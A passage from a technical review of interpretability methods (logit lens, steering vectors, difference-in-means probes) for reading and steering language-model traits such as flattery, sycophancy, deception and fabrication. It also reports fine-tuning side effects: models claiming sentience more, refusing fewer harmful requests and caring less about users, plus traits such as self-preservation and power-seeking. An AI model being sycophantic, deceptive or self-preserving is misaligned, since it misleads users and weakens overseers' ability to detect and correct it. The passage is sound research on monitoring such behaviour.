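A more basic objection is that Nadaf applied the lens to activations from bare questions, and the base Llama model answers only 8% of those correctly on the capitals task. With five examples in the prompt, it answers 84% correctly. The model evidently encodes the capitals but doesn't usually output them without examples. A lens score of 0.056 therefore roughly matches what the model was about to output. By the definition used for missed traits, this is closer to a correct negative than to a miss.

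Nadaf also ran the lens on steered activations. For capitals on the base Llama, the highest lens score at any layer was 0.078, although steering accuracy was 0.880. At the last layer, the lens is simply the model's own output, so its score there would have been high if the steered model had begun most replies with the capital. The scores most likely differ because steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens score counts only the very next one. A reply that started with "the city of" before naming the capital would pass only the steering test. The lens run may also have used a weaker steering setting than the best one. Either way, the 82-point gap is not good evidence that the answer bypassed the unembedding.

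On the instruction-tuned Mistral, by contrast, steering raised the lens score for object colours from 0.012 to 0.918. The answer was easy to read with the lens once the model was doing the task.

The counts depend on the scoring too. Nadaf's stated rule is that steering succeeds if its average accuracy over the eight templates exceeds 0.10, but the published counts match the accuracy on the best template. The 0.880 for capitals is also a best-template figure, and the average is 0.665. Applying the stated rule to Nadaf's own averages gives the right-hand column:

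| Lens finds the answer | Steering works | Published | Using average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 58 | 53 |
| yes | no | 3 | 8 |
| no | yes | 10 | 9 |
| no | no | 1 | 2 |

The pattern Nadaf expected is then almost as common as the one in the title. But three of the eight cases come from the sentiment task and should probably not count. That task has only two polarities, so guessing would score around 0.5 and easily pass the threshold.

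The result about word lists holds up best. Function vectors for plurals and past tenses steered well under any scoring, yet they still projected to fragments. This supports the narrower claim that a direction's word list is a poor test of whether the direction works. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all of the tasks have short, definite answers, so the percentages may not carry over to dispositions such as flattery.

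### Reading without control

The Gemma experiment on invented places was the reverse case, because the probe was perfect but steering with the difference in means backfired. Galeone and colleagues compare this with a behaviour where the same direction works for both reading and steering. When asked for JSON, a data format, the same model always wrapped it in a markdown code fence. The researchers subtracted the unembedding row for the fence marker from the row for JSON's opening brace. Activations from fenced and unfenced replies separated along this direction, and adding it removed the fence on every query. None of 100 random directions did so.

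This is about the easiest case possible, because the behaviour is choosing one token over another and the direction is the difference between those two tokens. Even so, a direction built from the average activations of fenced and unfenced replies was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked.

Galeone and colleagues built a second detector for invented places by hand. They averaged the unembedding rows of cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for confident ones, such as "The". The resulting direction separated real places from invented ones about as well as the difference in means did, although the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.11. It steered much better, reducing fabrication from about 70% to 40% without causing false refusals. So the behaviour was partly steerable, but the difference in means failed to steer it.

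One reason may be that the later layers hardly use the distinction at that position. Just before the reply about the invented country Norlandia, the lens gave about 99% probability to "Nor", the start of the name, and removing the hand-built detection component barely changed this prediction. However, the spread of probability over the lens's top five tokens did separate invented from real places, with an AUROC of 0.913 at layer 25, even though the tokens themselves did not show the difference.

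Galeone and colleagues make a lot of the angle between detection and control. They built a refusal direction from words such as "cannot", and found that its cosine similarity with the hand-built detector was 0.12 in Gemma and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. They see this small positive value as a robust signature of the gap. But the word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all token rows were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give

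$$\cos = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}}{\sqrt{2/5}\,\sqrt{1/2}} \approx 0.11$$

Real token rows are neither, but the calculation suggests that most of the reported similarity could come from the choice of words. The behavioural results don't depend on that similarity. Galeone and colleagues warn against using the cosine to predict whether a behaviour can be steered, because their separately built directions were nearly perpendicular for both behaviours.

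They also tried rotating the hand-built detector by 15° towards the refusal direction. On a harder set of questions, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented things and from 13% to 60% for subtler ones, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. These increases are relative to no steering, so they don't show that the rotation helped. In a smaller trial with 20 invented places, the model refused 90% of the time with the rotated direction and 85% with the unrotated one, a difference of one question.

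Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, report what looks like a more complete failure of the logit lens. They took correct chains of reasoning from Gemma-2-9B, changed one step, cut off the rest and let the model continue. The model sometimes ignored the error, sometimes corrected it and sometimes followed it to a wrong answer. The logit lens didn't separate these cases. The answer token's logit differed by an average of 0.017 near the end of the model, and the curves over the layers looked the same.

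Trained probes did better. A probe with a hidden layer predicted whether the error would carry through with 86.2% accuracy, and a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.78. Jia and Mu then took the direction from a linear probe at layer 21 and added it to the activations at strengths from −10 to +10. In cases where the error had not originally carried through, none of the 726 steered runs went wrong. In cases where it had, the error rate stayed around 94% at every strength. Adding random directions gave about the same results.

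One fairly ordinary explanation is that the probe may partly recognise hard questions. The model followed errors in 3.9% of runs on grade-school maths, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems, and the probes learned from all three together. A direction that tracks question difficulty would therefore predict when the model follows an error, even if it didn't cause the model to do so. Difficulty can't be the full explanation, at least for a related probe that predicts when the model ignores an error. On the general-knowledge questions alone, that probe beat the best constant guess by 21 points when checked against human labels.

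The other explanation is that the push was too small. Jia and Mu scaled their direction to length one and multiplied it by at most 10, so their strongest intervention had length 10. In Nadaf's experiments on the same model, successful function vectors had an average length of about 277 before any multiplication. The layers and tasks differ, so these lengths aren't directly comparable. But if a push of length 10 is too weak to do anything at layer 21, that would explain why the probe direction and the random ones performed equally.

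Jia and Mu also steered with eight directions at once, taken from a probe for all three outcomes. At the strongest setting, this changed the outcome in 14 of 57 error-following cases (25%), compared with 5% or less for any single direction. The sample is small, but the result suggests that steering with a single direction failed at least partly because of the method.

### Many vectors with the same effect

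When steering does work, it is tempting to conclude that the vector is the model's representation of the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't establish this. Suppose $v_0$ is a direction that has no effect on the output, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and $v + v_0$ steers exactly as $v$ does. There are infinitely many such vectors, and no behavioural test can say which is the right one.

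Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the later layers use the first and ignore the second. Steering with (1, 1.8) then has the same effect as steering with (1, −1.8), although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.53. If the unembedding rows for "praise" and "river" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), as before, the logit lens ranks "river" first for (1, 1.8) and "praise" first for (1, −1.8). The words the logit lens lists for a steering vector can therefore depend on a component that doesn't affect the model's behavior.

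The derivation is a first-order approximation, and $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. A direction with no effect on one prompt may well have an effect on another, so exact equivalence across all prompts is doubtful. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore test for approximate equivalence on five traits, including politeness, truthfulness and agreeableness, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

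In one experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared a difference in means with the first principal component from the same prompts. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the effects on behaviour differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. The lowest similarity was for sentiment in Llama, where the effects differed by 0.19. In another experiment, adding a random perpendicular vector to the difference in means changed its effect by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

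The second experiment may be a weaker test than it sounds, because the perpendicular vectors had length one. If the original vector was much longer, adding one of them would barely have changed its direction. Nadaf's function vectors for the same Llama model had an average length of about 16, and adding a perpendicular vector of length one to a vector of that length turns it by less than 4°. The comparison with PCA has a different problem. Two vectors also have similar effects if neither does very much, so the comparison is evidence of equivalence only to the extent that each vector clearly changes behaviour compared with no steering.

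The general point has support independent of these experiments, though. Galeone and colleagues found two nearly perpendicular directions that both detect invented places, and the algebra gives good reason to expect that two nearly perpendicular directions can also both steer the same trait.

### What steering can establish about a missed trait

Suppose the logit lens shows nothing for the flattering model, but adding a difference-in-means direction makes it flatter more. This shows only that the model can flatter when pushed, which was already clear from its outputs, and not that the lens missed something in the original activations. The same direction might well make the untrained model flatter too, just as function vectors made Llama name capitals it wouldn't otherwise have named.

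Subtracting the direction is more informative. If flattery drops, the replies stay coherent, and subtracting random directions of the same length has no such effect, then the model was probably relying on something that overlaps with this direction. In that case, an unrelated word list for the direction counts as a miss. Calling this vector "the flattery direction" would still be too strong, since other vectors could have passed the same test.

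A failed steering attempt supports much weaker conclusions than a successful one. The steering vector may have been too small, the behaviour may need several directions, or the readout may have picked a direction that only correlates with the trait. The trait could still be present in all three cases, and a probe that predicts it on new examples is still evidence that the activations carry information about it. Before concluding that the model doesn't use a particular direction, a researcher should at least show that a vector of the same length in another direction, added at the same layers, does change the behaviour.

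## When does a difference in means lose the trait?

Steering can fail because the direction was wrong to begin with. The usual direction is a difference in means, which is an estimate made up of three parts:

$$w = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-} = \delta + b + \varepsilon$$

The trait difference $\delta$ is the average change in the activations that comes with the trait. The confound $b$ is the average effect of everything else that differs between the two groups of examples, such as length or topic. The noise $\varepsilon$ comes from averaging a limited number of examples. More data of the same kind reduces the noise but not the confound. Even a perfect estimate of $\delta$ can be a poor readout, because unrelated features vary strongly along it or because the trait moves the activations in different directions in different contexts.

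### Too few examples

Suppose the activations within each group have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. The average of $n$ independent activations has covariance $\Sigma/n$, and subtracting one average from another adds their variances. Summing over the coordinates gives the expected squared length of the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

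The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the total variance over all coordinates. Every coordinate contributes noise, even if the trait affects only one direction.

Take 4,096 coordinates, a common width for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Let each have a variance of 1, and let the trait move the average by 3. With 100 examples per group, the expected squared length of the noise is 4,096 × 0.02 ≈ 82, so the noise is about 9 long, three times the trait difference. In so many dimensions the noise is nearly perpendicular to $\delta$, which gives

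$$\cos(w, \delta) \approx \frac{3}{\sqrt{9 + 82}} \approx 0.31$$

If the noise is Gaussian, a threshold halfway between the groups classifies a new example correctly with probability $\Phi(\tfrac{3}{2}\cos(w,\delta))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The true direction would classify 93% of new examples correctly.

| Examples per group | Length of noise | Cosine with $\delta$ | Accuracy on new examples | Accuracy on the training examples |
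|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 0.31 | 68% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.72 | 86% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 92% | 94% |

Accuracy on the training examples is misleading because the distance between their two averages is the full length of $w$, including the part due to noise. Even if the trait had no effect on the activations, 100 examples per group would put the two training averages about nine standard deviations apart. A plot of the training examples along $w$ would then show perfect separation, which would disappear on new data.

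A cosine of 0.31 is still about 20 times the typical cosine between two random directions in this space, so steering along $w$ could work if the later layers mostly ignore the noise. But about 90% of the squared length of $w$ is noise, so the logit lens would rank tokens mostly by the noise.

The problem is usually smaller in real data. If each flattering reply is paired with a plain reply to the same question, whatever the question contributes to both activations cancels, and only the variation in the differences adds noise. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly such estimates stabilise as pairs are added. The experiment used 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and activations from layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. For most datasets, the vector from 100 pairs had a cosine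 similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500.

Those 100 pairs came from the same 500, so even vectors of pure noise would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{100/500} \approx 0.45$. If the noise is independent between pairs, a measured cosine of 0.9 corresponds to about 0.87 with the vector that unlimited data would give. So 100 pairs were enough for most of these datasets, and noise was not the main problem. It helped that Braun recorded the activation on the answer itself, such as "Yes" or "No", where the two members of a pair differ a lot. An average over long, free-form replies may need more examples.

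### Examples that differ in more than the trait

A confound can do as much damage as noise. If it is perpendicular to the trait difference and four times as long, then

$$\cos(w, \delta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4^2}} \approx 0.24$$

Suppose that flattery adds 1 to the first coordinate, and that the flattering replies in the dataset are also long, which adds 4 to the second. The difference in means is (1, 4). A short flattering reply at (1, 0) scores 1, while a long plain reply at (0, 4) scores 16. The readout would work well on held-out replies from the same dataset, where length also predicts flattery, but it would fail on data where plain replies are just as long. The logit lens would mostly show tokens associated with length.

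Format, topic and refusals can cause the same problem. A researcher who collects deceptive replies to harmful requests and honest replies to harmless ones may end up with a direction for refusal instead of deception.

Balancing the data is the obvious remedy. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction in the LLaMA-2 models using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". True statements of this kind also tend to be probable text. In LLaMA-2-70B, truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.85 on them, so a difference between true and false statements could partly reflect how closely the model associates "Paris" with "France". In the negated versions ("is not in"), the correlation was −0.63. If the confound has the same size and the opposite sign in the two sets, pooling them removes it:

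$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta + b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta - b) = \delta$$

Marks and Tegmark therefore trained some of their probes on both sets together. They also built a dataset of nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings to check that their directions represented more than how probable a text is.

Balancing doesn't always work, though. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised whether the answer that showed the trait was "A" or "B", and where relevant "Yes" or "No", so that neither could dominate the average. Steering still worked better for one answer than the other, favouring "A" in one dataset and "B" in another. In many datasets, these biases explained much of the variation in steering effect between examples. The vector itself may not encode the answer letter, since later layers could also respond to it differently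 depending on the options.

How a researcher elicits the trait can also be a confound. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. Some contained an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some five worked examples, and some already included the answer. The cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

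If each vector is the same $\delta$ plus its own confound, and the confounds are equally long and perpendicular to $\delta$ and to each other, then the cosine between any two vectors is the square of their cosine with $\delta$. A similarity of 0.07 would then mean a cosine with the trait of only 0.26, close to the example with the fourfold confound. The real confounds surely overlap, since the most similar vectors came from prompts that shared much of their text. A high similarity between two vectors can therefore reflect a shared confound instead of the trait.

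Agreement between pairs has the same weakness. Braun found that when the prompts contained an instruction and no answer, a vector computed from ten pairs usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from the full set. Yet vectors from these prompts steered the model no better than vectors from other kinds of prompt. The vectors probably agree so quickly because every pair contains the same kind of instruction, which has a nearly constant effect on the activations. The resulting direction is very stable, but it may represent "the prompt asked for this behaviour" more than the behaviour itself.

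In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) built contrast vectors for sycophancy and for the six traits of a standard personality model, using 200 pairs of examples for each. In small Llama and Qwen models, the sycophancy vector aligned most strongly with extraversion. Jain and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be partly composed of such traits. But the alignment could also come from a confound, such as an enthusiastic style shared by the sycophantic and extraverted examples, or from a component common to many trait directions. The results are preliminary, and the researchers plan to vary the language and style of the examples to reduce this overlap.

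### Unrelated features that drown out the trait

Even without confounds or noise, when $w = \delta$, the readout can fail because a reply's score includes every feature that varies along $w$. For example, in a model with two coordinates, flattery might move the average by (2, 2), while the subject of conversation gives the first coordinate a variance of 100, compared with 1 for the second. Scoring with $w = (2, 2)$ separates the group averages by 8, but the scores within each group have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4 \cdot 100 + 4 \cdot 1} \approx 20$. A threshold halfway between the averages classifies only 58% of replies correctly.

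Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this by giving less weight to directions that vary a lot within each group:

$$w_{\mathrm{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}\delta = (0.02,\ 2)$$

The corrected weights are close to zero on the first coordinate and classify 84% of examples correctly. They point 44° away from the trait difference. Applying the logit lens to these weights would show almost none of the effect that flattery has on the first coordinate.

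A good classifier can even put a large weight on a coordinate that contains no information about the trait. Suppose flattery adds 1 to the first coordinate only, while the topic adds the same large amount to both. A flattering reply might be at (6, 5) and a plain one on another topic at (9, 9). The weights (1, −1) give them scores of 1 and 0, because subtracting the second coordinate removes the topic. The trait difference is (1, 0), so half of the squared length of the weights comes from a coordinate that flattery doesn't change. So a probe can be accurate while its weights produce a word list about something else. Multiplying LDA weights by the covariance undoes LDA's correction and recovers the difference in means, since $\Sigma w_{\mathrm{LDA}} = \delta$, and this is the better direction to interpret.

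Marks and Tegmark describe the same problem in logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe. If the direction for truth isn't perpendicular to the direction for an unrelated feature, the regression's weights tilt away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature. Their alternative, mass-mean probing, uses the plain difference in means as the direction. They apply the covariance correction only when the new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, because unrelated features may vary differently in other data. To estimate $\Sigma$, they first subtract each group's average, so the trait difference doesn't count as variance.

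In their experiments, mass-mean probes classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and the probes' directions had more causal effect on the model's outputs. Later benchmarks broadly support the accuracy result. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the average gap between difference in means and a supervised classifier was small, but it was much larger on the hard cases. Unrelated variance is one possible cause of the larger gap.

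Estimating $\Sigma$ takes a lot of data. With 4,096 coordinates and only 200 examples, the estimated matrix has no inverse. A common fix is to add a multiple of the identity matrix, giving $\Sigma + \lambda I$. As $\lambda$ grows, the corrected direction approaches the plain difference in means and depends less on the estimate of $\Sigma$.

The correction can also make two groups look separable when they aren't. Braun fitted LDA to 1,000 activations per dataset. Even for a behaviour that was hard to steer, the two groups didn't overlap along the LDA direction, although they overlapped considerably along the difference in means. This doesn't establish that the difference in means missed a linear signal, because Braun measured the separation on the same activations used to fit the LDA direction. When there are more coordinates than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the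 training data perfectly, even with shuffled labels. Showing that LDA had found a real difference would require a test on held-out examples.

### Traits that cancel out

A difference in means averages over contexts, so it relies on the trait moving the activations in roughly the same direction in all of them. Suppose that agreeing with the user adds $\delta$ when the user states an opinion and subtracts $\delta$ when the user asks for feedback. With equal numbers of both contexts, the difference in means is zero. With a 60:40 split it is $0.2\,\delta$, which modest noise would hide. An ordinary linear probe on the balanced data does no better than chance, because no single set of weights fits both contexts.

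Marks and Tegmark found a pattern like this in LLaMA-2-13B. True and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite one. In the 70B model, both sets separated along the same direction. But the 13B model may have represented a different feature rather than truth with two different signs. For example, the feature could be whether the first number is larger, which makes "larger" statements true and "smaller" statements false. In that case, a near-zero difference in means on the pooled data would correctly reflect the lack of a visible common truth direction, but it would hide a strong signal in each half.

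Marks and Tegmark also report a case in which a single direction captures only part of the difference. At layer 12 of the 13B model, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and true and false negations of those statements separated along a roughly perpendicular one. Showing the full separation in both sets therefore takes two dimensions. In later layers the directions lined up. They observed this in visualisations of the main directions of variation, and they explain it as a mixture of two features. One tracks truth in both sets, while the other, such as close association between two words, tracks truth in one set and falsehood in the other.

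Averaging perpendicular directions weakens the difference in means but doesn't reduce it to zero. If a trait has $k$ equally long, mutually perpendicular directions, one in each of $k$ equally common contexts, the difference in means has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each direction. With nine contexts, a separation of 3 shrinks to 1 along $w$, and accuracy within each context drops from 93% to 69%.

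A curved arrangement can also have a mean difference of zero. For example, plain replies might sit at (0, 0) and flattering replies at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), depending on the kind of compliment. Both groups then average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them, but distance from the centre does. A probe with a hidden layer could learn this distance.

There is some evidence of cancellation in real contrast vectors, but it is hard to interpret. Braun compared the lengths of single-pair differences with the length of their average. In the datasets that were easiest to steer, a single difference was about twice as long as the average, and in the hardest it was more than four times as long. At a ratio of four, a typical difference has a cosine of about 0.25 with the average vector. Braun concludes that some behaviours have no single linear direction.

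The ratio alone doesn't establish that, because ordinary variation between pairs or successful balancing would also produce it. When the trait answer is "A" in half of the pairs and "B" in the other half, each difference contains a component for the letter, and these components cancel in the average, as the researcher intended. The single differences are then long relative to the average even if the trait has one consistent direction.

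The cosine similarities between pairs would help tell these cases apart. Ordinary variation at a ratio of four gives cosines scattered around a small positive value, about 1/16. A trait with opposite signs in two contexts gives two clusters, one positive and one negative. If the clusters match the answer letters, the format is the cause, but if they match a difference in context, the trait may be cancelling out. A simpler precaution is to compute a separate difference in means for each context and compare them before pooling.

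### How reliable contrast directions are in practice

In the first large study of steering reliability, Tan and colleagues computed steering vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they measured how steering changed the model's preference for the answer that shows the trait over the one that doesn't. In several datasets, steering shifted this preference in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions, a failure that an average effect can hide. In some of the hardest datasets, the effects formed two clusters. Opposite signs would produce this pattern, but the answer biases could also be responsible.

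Braun and colleagues repeated this kind of test on Llama-2-7B-Chat with their seven types of prompt. About a third of the test questions moved the wrong way overall, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. A vector with no consistent effect would move about half of them the wrong way, so the vectors ranged from nearly reliable to useless. Datasets that were easy to steer with one type of prompt were usually easy to steer with the others. Tan and colleagues found that similar datasets were steerable in both of their models. Both results suggest that the behaviour and its dataset matter more than exactly how the vector is made.

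Steering worked better on datasets where the individual differences in the training data agreed closely with their average and the two groups separated well along it. Poor agreement or separation is therefore a useful warning sign for a readout, although the instruction prompts had high agreement and no better results. Both studies measure steering on a choice between two short answers in models from 2023 and early 2024, so they don't show how often the same vectors would fail to detect a trait in ordinary conversation.

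Results on newer models and open-ended text are more favourable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited an "evil" character from OLMo-3-7B using a description of the character, a dialogue and a story. They computed a vector from each format and tested it on all three. On average, the vectors raised a judge model's rating of evil by 10 to 13 points out of 100, from a baseline of 1.6. The increase was statistically significant in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was the dialogue vector on stories, which raised the rating by 3.7 points. A direction found with one format therefore mostly carried over to the others, although this comparison covers only one, fairly blatant, trait. Effects also varied a lot between replies, with standard deviations of 18 to 35 points.

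The same experiments show that an inaccurate direction can still steer a model. The earliest vectors that could be extracted during training had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they changed the finished model's behaviour. In the case with 100 noisy examples, the direction had a similar cosine and was poor at classifying.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) asked Llama 3.2-3B to answer questions in roles such as "flatterer" and "people pleaser", or "critic" and "skeptic", and subtracted the average activations of one set of roles from those of the other. They did the same for deceptive and honest roles. The resulting directions, which were not trained on the test data, gave useful detection scores on ten other datasets, five for each behaviour, though they worked better on some than on others. The results held up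 on an 8-billion-parameter model.

Mahadik and Skapars also trained ordinary probes on one dataset and tested them on another. The probes often transferred poorly, but reducing the activations to three coordinates derived from the roles improved transfer between most pairs of datasets. The reduction made some probes worse on their own dataset, as one would expect if they had been using features specific to that dataset.

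Averaging over varied roles and questions probably helps because each brings a different confound. If every source adds a perpendicular confound four times as long as the trait difference, averaging 16 sources shrinks the confound to the same length as the trait difference and raises the cosine with the trait direction from 0.24 to 0.71. Adding more pairs from a single source would leave the cosine at 0.24. For a fixed number of examples, using more kinds of contrast is therefore usually better than using more pairs of one kind.

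Sycophancy didn't behave like one trait. The five datasets formed two clusters, and raw probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters reflect real differences inside the model. Three of the five datasets come from a single benchmark, so a shared format may partly explain the clusters. Each dataset also has only 22 to 40 test examples, so small differences between scores are weak evidence. Still, a sycophancy direction from one cluster could detect almost no sycophancy in the other, even when the model is plainly sycophantic in both.

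It is also unclear how far results carry over between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two related kinds of steering vector on up to 36 models and found that performance varied widely between model families and sizes. This finding may not apply to traits, because the vectors encoded word tasks such as translation and neither kind was a plain difference in means. But most evidence on trait directions comes from studies of one or two models, too few to rule out similar variation.

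## How do components shared by many traits hide their differences?

A confound in one trait direction distorts that direction. A confound in all of them also makes the traits look alike. This happens easily, because researchers usually compute directions for a whole set of traits with one procedure, and whatever the procedure itself adds to the activations then appears in every direction. Let $g$ be this shared component and $u_i$ the part that belongs only to trait $i$:

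$$w_i = g + u_i$$

Suppose that $g$ has length 3, and that every $u_i$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $g$. Then

$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\|g\|^2 + u_i \cdot u_j}{\|g\|^2 + 1} = \frac{9 + \cos(u_i, u_j)}{10}$$

Two unrelated traits have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and exact opposites have one of 0.8, so flattery and harsh criticism could look like nearly the same trait.

Ranking the similarities doesn't reliably help. Suppose flattery has a related trait, and the parts specific to each trait have a cosine of 0.3. The two full directions have a cosine of 0.93. An unrelated direction whose specific part is half as long has a cosine of 0.936 with flattery, because $g$ makes up more of it. Flattery's nearest neighbour is therefore the direction with the weakest trait-specific part, not the most similar trait.

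The logit lens has the same problem. A token's score is its dot product with $g$ plus its dot product with $u_i$. If $g$ has length 3, and $u_i$ and the token vectors have length 1, a word with a cosine of 0.3 to $g$ gets 0.9 points from it, while a word with a cosine of 0.8 to $u_i$ gets only 0.8 points from that. The top-scoring words are then much the same for every trait in the set and describe the procedure.

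### Where shared components come from

The average activation on examples of trait $i$ contains a third part, an offset $m$ that is present in practically all of the model's activations:

$$\bar{h}_i = m + g + u_i$$

Researchers knew of such offsets before today's language models. Mu and Viswanath studied older systems that give each word one fixed vector in *All-but-the-Top* (2017). The vectors had a common mean, between a sixth and a half as long as a typical vector. Subtracting this mean and a few leading directions that largely tracked word frequency brought the similarities between words closer to human judgements.

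Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, showed that the shared offset can hide differences between genres in a logit lens readout. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and applied the logit lens to each average. All three gave the same top five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the average over general training text, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "magical", science fiction gave "interstellar", and sports gave "victorious" and "cheering".

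A difference in means removes $m$, because both groups contain it, but not $g$ if only the examples with the trait contain it. This is usually the case when a researcher compares a fine-tuned model with the original, since fine-tuning has some general effects whatever the training data are about.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured such effects in behaviour. They trained three models to show 24 traits, one trait per training run, and scored each result on all the other traits. They then predicted each side effect from the average side effect of the other runs on the same model. Even without using the identity of the trained trait, these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the measured side effects. In the chat model Qwen3.5-9B, the average run made the model claim sentience more, refuse fewer harmful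 requests and care less about the user. Across the 24 traits, these average shifts had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the chat model and its base version, so training on almost any trait seems to undo some of the chat training.

Prompting produces a different shared component. If the examples with a trait come from a model playing a role, and the examples without it come from the same model acting as its usual assistant, every trait's direction includes the general effect of leaving the assistant persona.

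### No opposites among 24 fine-tuned models

Hunter and colleagues also looked for the 24 traits in activations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base once per trait, ran every model on 50 neutral prompts, and took the average shift in activations from the base model at layer 31 as the trait's direction. The 276 pairwise cosines between these directions were all positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, and a shared axis accounted for about 52% of each direction's norm. This axis probably reflects something learned in every run, such as answering questions in the style of the demonstrations. It can't be a drift back towards the base model, because fine-tuning started from that model.

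They then projected out the shared axis and checked pairs of traits that they expected to be opposites from their behavioural analysis, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. These pairs were no more opposed than random pairs (permutation test, p = 0.68).

The shared axis makes up 52% of each direction's norm, which is a length, so it contributes about $0.52^2 \approx 0.27$ to each cosine. The rest of each direction has a squared length of about 0.73. Two traits whose remainders were exact opposites would then have a cosine of 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46, which is negative even without removing the shared axis. The lowest observed cosine, 0.09, corresponds to a cosine of only about −0.25 between the remainders. But if the 52% refers to squared length, exactly opposite remainders would give a cosine of 0.04, and the lowest observed cosine would correspond to −0.90 between the remainders.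 Both calculations are rough because they assume that the shared axis makes up the same share of every direction.

Hunter and colleagues conclude that the opposition in behaviour does not appear in the geometry of the activations. They may be right, because a model could become more caring through one change and more acquisitive through another, and later layers could turn the two into opposite behaviour even if their directions weren't opposite. The measurement also detected some structure, since one of the six behavioural factors, empathy, reappeared as an axis of variation in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

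The opposition may also exist but be missed by this measurement. Neutral prompts give a model little occasion to be caring or acquisitive. There was also no positive control, because each trait had only one fine-tuned model. One such control would be a pair of models trained for low and high power-seeking, which should point away from each other once the shared axis is removed. If even that pair didn't look opposed, the null result for the other pairs would be very weak evidence against opposition.

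The choice of opposites is another weakness. The experiment used an earlier version of the dataset and took its predicted opposites from an earlier behavioural analysis with six factors. Two of the pairs were honest humility against utilitarian ethics and self-preservation against effort, which are hardly natural opposites. The current analysis, on newer models, has three factors. Self-preservation has almost no connection to any of them, and effort is no longer among the traits. The null result may partly reflect poorly chosen pairs, so it is weak evidence that the activations contain no opposition.

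Opposed traits can show up in activations under other conditions. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, computed directions for 385 trait scales, such as cowardly to brave, in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered the same scenarios as characters from each end of the scale, and the direction was the difference between the two average activations. Because both ends involve playing a role, the general effect of role-play cancels:

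$$(g + u_i) - (g - u_i) = 2u_i$$

The correlations between these directions were similar to those between human ratings of fictional characters on the same scales ($r$ = 0.77), including which traits go together and which oppose each other.

Averaging such directions is a poor test of whether they have anything in common, because which end of a scale comes first is arbitrary. If all 385 directions lay on a single line and pointed either way at random, their mean would typically be only $1/\sqrt{385} \approx 5\%$ as long as each of them, but PCA would still find the line. The first two principal components of the real directions account for 59% of their variance, so these directions have a lot in common.

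Geng and colleagues also measured activations on replies that express the trait, whereas Hunter and colleagues used neutral prompts. Geng and colleagues' result therefore shows that a model registers opposition in text, but not that two models trained towards opposite dispositions would differ in opposite ways on unrelated questions.

### How to remove a shared component

The simplest remedy is to subtract the average of all the trait directions from each one:

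$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i - \bar{w}$$

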